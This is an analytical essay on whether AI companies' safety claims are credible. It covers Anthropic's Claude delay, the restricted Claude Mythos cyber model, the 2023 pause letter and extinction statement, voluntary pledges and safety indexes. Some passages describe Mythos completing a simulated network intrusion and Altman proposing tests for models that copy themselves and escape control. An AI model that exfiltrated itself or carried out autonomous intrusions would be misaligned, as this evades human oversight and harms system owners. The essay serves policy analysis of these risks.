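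### Claude before ChatGPT

According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic first held back a product in 2022, when it chose not to release an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. He was less worried about what users might do with Claude than about how competitors would respond. A release might have started an arms race and left too little time to make such systems safe. When ChatGPT started the race anyway, Anthropic decided it could go ahead, and it released Claude in March 2023. Amodei said on a podcast years later, as NDTV reported, that the world had probably gained a few months and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

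CSET praised the delay in its 2023 report on costly signals. It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, meaning one that Anthropic could not recover through its later conduct. It contrasted Anthropic's patience with the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT and concluded that the company wanted to encourage better industry norms rather than gain market share later.

The timing supports this reading. If Anthropic held back its chatbot to avoid starting a race, it had no reason to keep waiting once another company had started one, and that is when it released it. Anthropic also did not announce in 2022 that it had a chatbot too powerful to release, which a company seeking publicity would have been tempted to do.

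One objection to CSET's reading is that Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" with hindsight. Few people in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to become one of the most popular products in the world, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did. The year-old company might also have held back because it lacked the staff or computing power to serve a large public, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

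Anthropic may have been able to recover the cost of delaying Claude. It later marketed itself as the more responsible supplier, and the story of the delay is part of that reputation. Some commentators suspect that news of Claude reached OpenAI and led it to release ChatGPT sooner, in which case the delay did little to prevent a race. They have no firm evidence for this, and it would not count against Anthropic's motives if it were true.

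The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders were worried about a race in 2022. The evidence would be much stronger if documents from the time showed a finished product, a forecast of its sales and a decision to wait.

### Altman's objection to the CSET report

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, was on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her for it. In an email that the *New York Times* obtained and Futurism quotes, he said the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a leak of users' data. He added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

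Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* reports, citing the same newspaper. Within weeks, Toner and other directors dismissed him, but he was back in his job a few days later. Toner has since alleged that he lied to other directors to try to get her removed.

Altman had a point about Toner's position, since readers could easily take a director's criticism as inside knowledge, even though she had written the report as a CSET researcher and addressed it to policymakers. But in the published parts of his email, he discusses the damage the report might do and does not dispute its account of how Anthropic had delayed Claude or how OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

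The quarrel showed that by late 2023 the head of the best-known AI company thought a few unfavorable pages in a policy report could do real harm. If a reputation for safety mattered that much, companies had more to gain from holding products back, and later decisions to do so were weaker evidence that they were worried.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

The public first heard of Claude Mythos through a leak, which thezvi discussed in *AI #162*, so Anthropic did not fully control the timing of the publicity. The company announced the model on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing*. It said that Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a few had survived decades of human review.

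Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before other developers had comparable models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It did not plan to release this version to the general public, but wanted to offer models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous output.

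The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed much of this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model. It failed a second simulation. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

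A newer version of Mythos passed both simulations in May. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also progressed faster than the institute's trend predicted. Anthropic's warning that others would soon catch up was therefore reasonable, but their progress also limited how much good a long delay could do.

Anthropic said in a progress report on May 22 that security researchers, nearly all of them at six independent firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Repairs elsewhere were slow. The volunteers and companies who maintain the software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic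 had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

These checks show that Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company with the same model and no concern about its dangers would have passed the same tests. The slow repairs strengthen the case for waiting, since an unrestricted release would have given attackers a tool for finding flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day it was announced.

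Skeptics saw the announcement as marketing. Anthropic had published a long report on the model's abilities, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before done for a model it was not selling. The announcement also promoted the model's record scores on several coding tests and listed the prices participants would pay once the free credits ran out. Many of those participants were among the world's largest software buyers.

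Events over the next two months gave skeptics more grounds for doubt. On May 22, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release, though it promised a release "in the near future". On June 2, it extended access to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). On June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, which brought the abilities of Mythos to ordinary subscribers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Fable came with extensive added safety controls (Barlow, 2026, *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*). Anthropic may have finished those controls in the 18 days after its May statement, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcements whether the safeguards were ready or the company had lowered its standard.

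Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous. The added safeguards partly answer it. Stratechery finds Anthropic's actions understandable and thinks the company stands out for how it justifies them.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety commitments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by The Next Web that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A few weeks later, Anthropic acted alone in holding back Mythos, without having promised to. But at the time it had the strongest model of this kind and few competitors to lose customers to.

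### What each company gave up

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude (2022–23) | Claude Mythos (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue given up | Little or none | Large in hindsight, probably much smaller in prospect | Nine weeks of general sales of one model, while the others stayed on sale |
| Length of delay | Nearly nine months | At least three months | Nine weeks to a public version with safeguards |
| Evidence of danger shown to outsiders | Samples, smaller versions, partners' studies | None at the time | Government tests, flaws checked by outside firms, a long technical report |
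| Publicity gained | Heavy | None at the time; praise in 2023 | Heavy |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the Mythos restriction cost, but the company's size gives some idea. PBS reported annualized revenue of $30 billion, or about $5.2 billion over nine weeks. If a general release would have raised sales by 5%, Anthropic gave up about $260 million. The $100 million in free use, valued at list prices, equals a little over one day's revenue, and it cost Anthropic less than that to provide. If the company was short of computing power, as fast-growing AI firms often are, it might have struggled to serve many more customers anyway, and the loss would be smaller.

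Claude and Mythos were also meant for very different buyers. People who want a chatbot tend to use whichever one is available and stay with it, so a company that delays its release can lose them for good. But businesses that fear cyberattacks have a reason to want a model that can break into almost anything, because it can also find the holes in their own systems. Withholding Mythos as dangerous told these businesses that it was extremely good, whereas a carmaker that withholds a car as dangerous tells buyers that the car is bad.

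The invented firms from earlier lose 14 in sales by delaying a model and gain 10 from being believed. Only the worried firm waited, because it also valued the harm it avoided at 8. If calling the product too dangerous to sell brings another 6 in publicity, the unworried firm comes out 2 ahead by delaying, so both firms wait.

A firm that delays a product secretly gains neither reputation nor publicity. A worried firm will then wait only if it expects to lose less than 8, and an unworried firm with a finished product will not wait at all. Of the three, a secret delay would therefore be the best evidence of worry, if outsiders could later confirm that the product was ready. The delay of Claude in 2022 comes closest, but its main weakness as evidence is the lack of that confirmation. The danger of Mythos is well documented, but Anthropic had so much to gain from announcing it that the restriction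 is only modest evidence of worry.

Governments have begun to change the incentives for calling a model dangerous. According to an October 2026 Lawfare account, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, three days after Fable's launch, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI soon limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A restriction requested by a government is weak evidence that the company itself is concerned. But if calling a model dangerous can get it taken off the market, a company that isn't worried about its model has a new reason not to call it dangerous. Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration when it announced Mythos in April, so it had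 some reason to expect trouble, but little reason to expect an order to withdraw its most advanced models.

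## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Anthropic says it had held back Claude to avoid a race between AI companies, which began when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. On May 30, 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No large technology company had made a similar statement in the 2010s. But they had not signed a longer letter in March that called on their companies to stop training more powerful models for six months.

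### OpenAI's plan and the pause letter

In its February 2023 blog post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Its main precaution was to release gradually stronger models, so that people and governments could adapt while the stakes were low. It left stricter measures for later, saying that "at some point" it might be important for outsiders to review a model before training began, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

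The post also offered reassurance. VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* quotes a reader who thanked Altman because "it was all getting rather scary". Scott Alexander was less reassured. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted "when climate change starts to be a real threat". OpenAI already had some restraints in place, including a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit, but it would decide for itself when to adopt the others.

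*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, 2023, quoted OpenAI's "at some point" sentence and answered, "That point is now." It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose it. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce.

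*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The staff suggested that a limit on the computation used in training could define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* reported that the signatories included Musk, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. The letter eventually received more than 31,000 signatures. Some early ones were false because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign.

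Very few of the signers had any work to pause. The institute said the request applied to "a very small pool of actors". A professor gave up no more by signing than by signing any other open letter, but Altman, Hassabis or Amodei would have been offering to pause work on their own company's next model.

### Why Altman did not sign the pause letter

Altman gave his reasons at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April. He said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also complained that an early draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the letter left out safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 (The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*).

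A month later, he told the Senate that OpenAI had already waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it. He wondered what companies would do after a six-month pause, and whether they would pause for another six. He preferred audits and safety standards for models over what he called a "calendar-clock pause".

Altman had a point, because a fixed period is a crude way to deal with a danger that depends on what models can do. But the institute wanted the laboratories to spend the six months writing the kind of standards he preferred. He also told the senators that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. If so, a pause would have delayed OpenAI very little, and it would have stopped rivals from overtaking GPT-4. Lost time therefore doesn't explain his refusal very well. He may have been more worried about outside verification, or about a temporary pause becoming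 a long one.

The institute believed that the laboratories would have liked a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. That September, its president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to halt their work. This is plausible, but the letter called for everyone to stop together, which would have eased the pressure. None of the reasons Altman gave the Senate for opposing the pause concerned rivals, though Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait". By the time Amodei gave his view of the letter in 2026, Anthropic was itself warning that the industry had no way to slow down.

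### Hinton leaves Google

On May 1, Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early research behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google and said he regretted his work. He called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary" and thought the systems might soon be more intelligent than people, according to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* describes an interview with MIT Technology Review in which he worried that "bad actors" would use AI to manipulate elections or incite violence.

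Hinton denied that he had left Google in protest. He left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said "has acted very responsibly" (DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023)). He was also 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire, so he gave up much less than a mid-career engineer would have.

Before he left Google, Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, kept some of his worries to himself, although he had no complaint about how the company treated him. Other employees, with more to lose, may well have done the same. A company could therefore have many worried employees even if none of them talk about danger.

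### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows how he spoke about extreme risk under oath, when others chose the questions.

Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman replied that he expected better jobs to replace those that AI destroyed, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

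Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared most that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, but he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

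Altman did touch on the subject. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to propose rules on the assumption that somebody might use AI to kill everyone, Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which is a test for loss of control. Near the end, he said the senators had rightly spent most of the hearing on current risks but should also discuss those from more capable systems. Marcus, who had pressed him earlier, told the senators that from the next seat he could clearly see Altman was sincere about his fears.

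Altman proposed three measures:

- a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a license
- safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release
- audits by independent experts

He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and wanted more room for startups and open-source developers. Marcus supported a new agency but warned of regulatory capture, in which expensive rules would "keep out the little players". The hearing doesn't establish which of these outcomes OpenAI wanted. The company's lobbying on particular bills in the same months is better evidence.

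Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company witness, sounded more like the technology firms of the 2010s. She said AI was "just a tool" and today's systems were "within our control". She accepted strict rules for the most dangerous uses but told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, a position she softened later in the hearing. Senator Dick Durbin, speaking of both witnesses, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, but only Altman was asking for his own company to need a license to build its product.

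### One sentence

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement of May 30. Its full text is, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organizers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A scientist who privately feared extinction might have kept quiet in case colleagues thought the fear absurd, and would find it easier to speak after seeing Hinton and Bengio at the top of a public list.

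Meyer's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said a longer text might bury the main point and that "people might object to small details". Altman had objected to the pause letter on such grounds. Hendrycks also left out policies, and hoped the statement would lead people to think about which ones might work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organizers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. They therefore avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

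The result was a sentence that people with very different views could sign. It gives no date or probability, so one signer could think the chance of extinction was 1% and another 50%. It doesn't specify what kind of AI system might cause extinction, or mention that several signers were trying to build such a system. It also doesn't call for any specific action, so people who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign it alongside people who wanted a government grant to build a safer version first.

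The statement's comparisons also had to suit a broad coalition. In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, a forum post announcing the statement, one reader was surprised that it left out climate change. Others replied that many people would not put AI on a par with climate change, and that American readers on the left and the right might have attacked the comparison. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed anyway. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

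| Company | Signers include | Did the chief executive sign? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; co-founders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis; Shane Legg, co-founder; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer; David Silver, researcher | Yes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, president | Yes |
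| Google | James Manyika, senior vice president; Marian Rogers Croak, vice president | No |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | No |
| Meta | None of its leaders | No |

Two of the signers had helped to launch the much milder Partnership on AI in 2016. Horvitz co-founded it, and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote DeepMind's announcement of it, signed in 2023 as the head of another AI company, Inflection AI. So the industry's stronger warning came partly from the same people, not only from new companies.

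### The people who did not sign

The organizers pointed out in their press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, but unlike them he did not sign (DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023)). According to Obsolete, he became one of the loudest proponents of the view that AI companies spread fear to capture their regulators.

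Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He thought AI might be bigger than the industrial revolution and bring abundance to everyone on Earth. He had been a little more cautious in February, when he said in an interview, which a reader transcribed under Obsolete's article, that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened and that companies should start with uses in which humans were unquestionably in charge. But his chief technology officer and chief scientific officer had signed the statement. Microsoft could therefore point to either position, depending on the audience, which is one reason to treat the signatures as personal.

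Mark Zuckerberg was more careful than he had been in 2016. In April 2024, he said only that nothing Meta or others were working on over the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risk. This reassurance left open what later systems might do. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, was blunter, telling the *New Yorker* in November 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question.

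The companies that offered reassurance had interests too. Nvidia sold more chips when companies trained bigger models, and according to Cade Metz's book, Zuckerberg had worried in 2014 about how lawmakers would see companies like his. If OpenAI's warnings may have been positioning, Meta's and Nvidia's dismissals may have been too. The fact that so many large firms dismissed the danger also counts against the idea that warning about extinction was simply the most profitable position in 2023.

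The missing names are weaker evidence than what the executives said. In the earlier example, 90% of concerned companies and 80% of unconcerned ones would sign a letter, so a refusal lowered the probability of concern from 50% to 33%. That calculation holds only if every company had the chance to sign. If the organizers had reached only half of each group, 55% of concerned companies and 60% of unconcerned ones would be missing from the list, and an absence would lower the probability only to 48%.

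Musk did not sign either, although he had warned about AI for years and signed the pause letter. Readers of the forum post guessed that the organizers had not asked him because he was too controversial. Marcus, who told the Senate that he had signed the pause letter "spiritually, not literally", also did not sign the statement. He thought the priority was to hold back mass releases until companies could show that the releases were safe.

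### What a signature was worth

Meyer, who was skeptical of extinction risk, wrote that the lack of detail was probably "a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without restricting what they could do next. He and the linguist Emily Bender also thought it drew attention away from the harm AI was already causing, though Hendrycks had said in the press release that the industry needed to face both present harm and the risk of extinction.

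Other critics suspected regulatory capture. A *Telegraph* article quoted on the forum argued that large firms can absorb the cost of heavy regulation but new entrants cannot. The statement proposed no rules, so it could not have kept anyone out of the market by itself. The charge makes more sense alongside Altman's call for licensing two weeks earlier, although he had asked Congress to spare small companies.

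Supporters replied that most of the signers were academics, who had no AI company to protect. Another commenter suggested that professors could also find it convenient to sign a letter about a distant catastrophe and then change nothing. The academics' signatures are good evidence that serious people believed in the risk, but they don't show why the executives signed. They may also have made it easier for executives to sign, since anyone who joined Hinton and Bengio was unlikely to look foolish.

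An executive who was unconcerned about AI could have signed the statement with almost no risk. Much of the public was ready to welcome the warning, since 61% of Americans in a poll the organizers cited said AI threatened humanity's future. The signatories made no promises, so outsiders could check only that the signatures were real. The pause letter called for a six-month pause, which outsiders could have monitored and which might have hurt the companies, and the laboratory heads did not sign it. Executives who wanted only to look responsible would have made the same choice, but so would worried executives who thought the pause was badly designed. Altman's explanation fits the second reading reasonably well.

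The better evidence that the executives who signed were sincere comes from before 2023. Altman, Legg and Dario Amodei had all taken the danger seriously before they had an AI company to promote, so they were repeating an old opinion when they signed. Altman also told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that was true, he had less to gain from a higher valuation, though he could still gain influence if people took OpenAI seriously. For executives with no earlier record of concern, the signature is very weak evidence of sincerity.

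However, even statements that are easy to make can be used against the people who make them. The Future of Life Institute had turned OpenAI's "at some point" against it within about a month, and Blumenthal had confronted Altman with an eight-year-old blog post. After May 30, any journalist or senator could do the same with the extinction statement, and a laboratory head who had signed it and later called the risk imaginary would have to explain the signature. This made it slightly harder for signers to deny the risk outright, but did not constrain them otherwise.

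Altman soon sounded more optimistic. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct." This does not contradict the statement, since a person can expect to survive a danger and still want governments to reduce it. The statement also did not oblige him to keep raising the risk, and he did not mention extinction in a September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI. The only drawback he named there was disruption to jobs.

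## Joint safety pledges and whether companies kept them

In July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, which committed its signatories to nothing, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for severe dangers. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement. Over the next year and a half, companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East made similar promises. Through these pledges, companies jointly acknowledged severe risks and made specific promises that outsiders could check.

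### Four sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the voluntary White House commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments gathered another set of promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and China's AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, gathered its own set later that year.

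| Pledge | Signers | Promises on severe risk | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking ability and for autonomous control of systems | No monitoring; companies publish reports on their models |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | 4 founders; Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 | Promote safe development and share good practice | Technical reports, but no grading of members |
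| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first, including Mistral, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu AI | Define intolerable levels of risk, and do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Each company publishes its own safety framework, due by February 2025 |
| AI Industry Alliance (December 2024) | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei | Test models before release and support safety research; no level of risk at which to stop | Companies' own disclosures; no penalty for a breach |

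In the White House commitments, companies promised to look for dangers but named no test result that would stop a release. The first version covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched its rivals. The September 2023 version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Signing also did not mean that a chief executive took the danger seriously. Nvidia signed that September, and two months later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven.

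The Seoul commitments went furthest, because the signers agreed that companies should not build some models until someone could make them safe. But each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had reached them. Some signers did not keep their promise to publish a safety framework, which was the easiest promise to check. In July 2026, about 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no published framework, and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

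### The argument for openness

IBM and Meta launched a rival group, the AI Alliance, in December 2023. It had more than 50 founding members, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and several universities. The members stressed openness, arguing that publishing models lets many independent researchers find faults and prevents a few companies from deciding for everyone what is safe.

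Mistral, which publishes its model weights, made much the same case in a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It said that decisions made "behind closed doors" by a handful of companies are themselves a risk. The usual reply is that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. Both dangers are real, and a company's view of which is worse tends to match its business interests. Free models help firms that sell chips or consulting and hurt those that sell access to models.

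But the two camps overlapped. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments and joined the Frontier Model Forum while helping to lead the Alliance. The Forum's four largest members had previously founded different groups with different partners, so membership is better evidence of whom a company wanted to work with than of how worried it was.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signers. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required.

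The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, one indicator ahead of Anthropic at 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but all six were also among the earliest signers, and the researchers suspect that the earliest signers already worked in ways that fit the commitments.

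Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. With three indicators, the 16 companies could earn 48 points in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. The other two companies scored lower than that but above zero, so they earned one each, bringing the total to 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

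Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The scores for protecting model weights may be too harsh, since a company can protect its weights well and have good reason not to explain how. The commitment to protect weights also made little sense for signers that hardly train models. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the results cannot show whether the pledge changed what they did.

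### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on safety in general, whatever the companies had promised. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them completed. The reviewers then graded each company in six domains, decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved, and explained their grades in writing. The institute averaged the results. The four highest-ranked companies received these grades, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary:

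| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Anthropic received an overall grade of C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. A B- is worth 2.7 on the usual American scale, so Anthropic missed one by 0.04 points. Such small differences matter little compared with the failing grades. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, and six of the nine companies failed on existential safety.

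The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than the published policies, at least for Anthropic, which kept its existing safeguards.

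The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. It organized the 2023 pause letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. The institute's Anthony Aguirre said that large technology companies "cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Several reviewers are also campaigners. David Krueger initiated the extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

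A reviewer who thinks the whole industry is reckless may give every company low grades, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. But the ranking may still be unfair to companies that publish their models' weights, as Mistral complained. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Public statements may also have counted in some companies' favor. The Future of Life Institute's evidence for the previous edition of its index listed the executives who had signed the extinction statement, and noted that the head of Z.ai had signed the institute's own call for a ban. Such signatures are weak evidence of concern because they don't bind the signer to anything. Still, the index and the White House study both put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three, even though they used different methods.

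### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to give serious help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it with stricter safeguards, and would have to wait if those safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

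The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it extended the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The new wording was in a footnote, and many readers still believed that the promise was unconditional.

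Anthropic also relaxed smaller rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for the next danger level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

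Anthropic (2026) lists these changes on a public page. It had reasons for them, such as that rushing tests makes them worse, but each change relaxed a rule that the company had just broken or would soon have had to meet.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It divided its old commitments into things it would do regardless of what its competitors did and things it recommended to the whole industry. It remained committed to the ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but made security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves an industry recommendation. Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months on the dangers of its models.

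Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high.
- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and Anthropic had counted on governments to help with the hardest safeguards.
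- No company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organization RAND had judged the highest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible".

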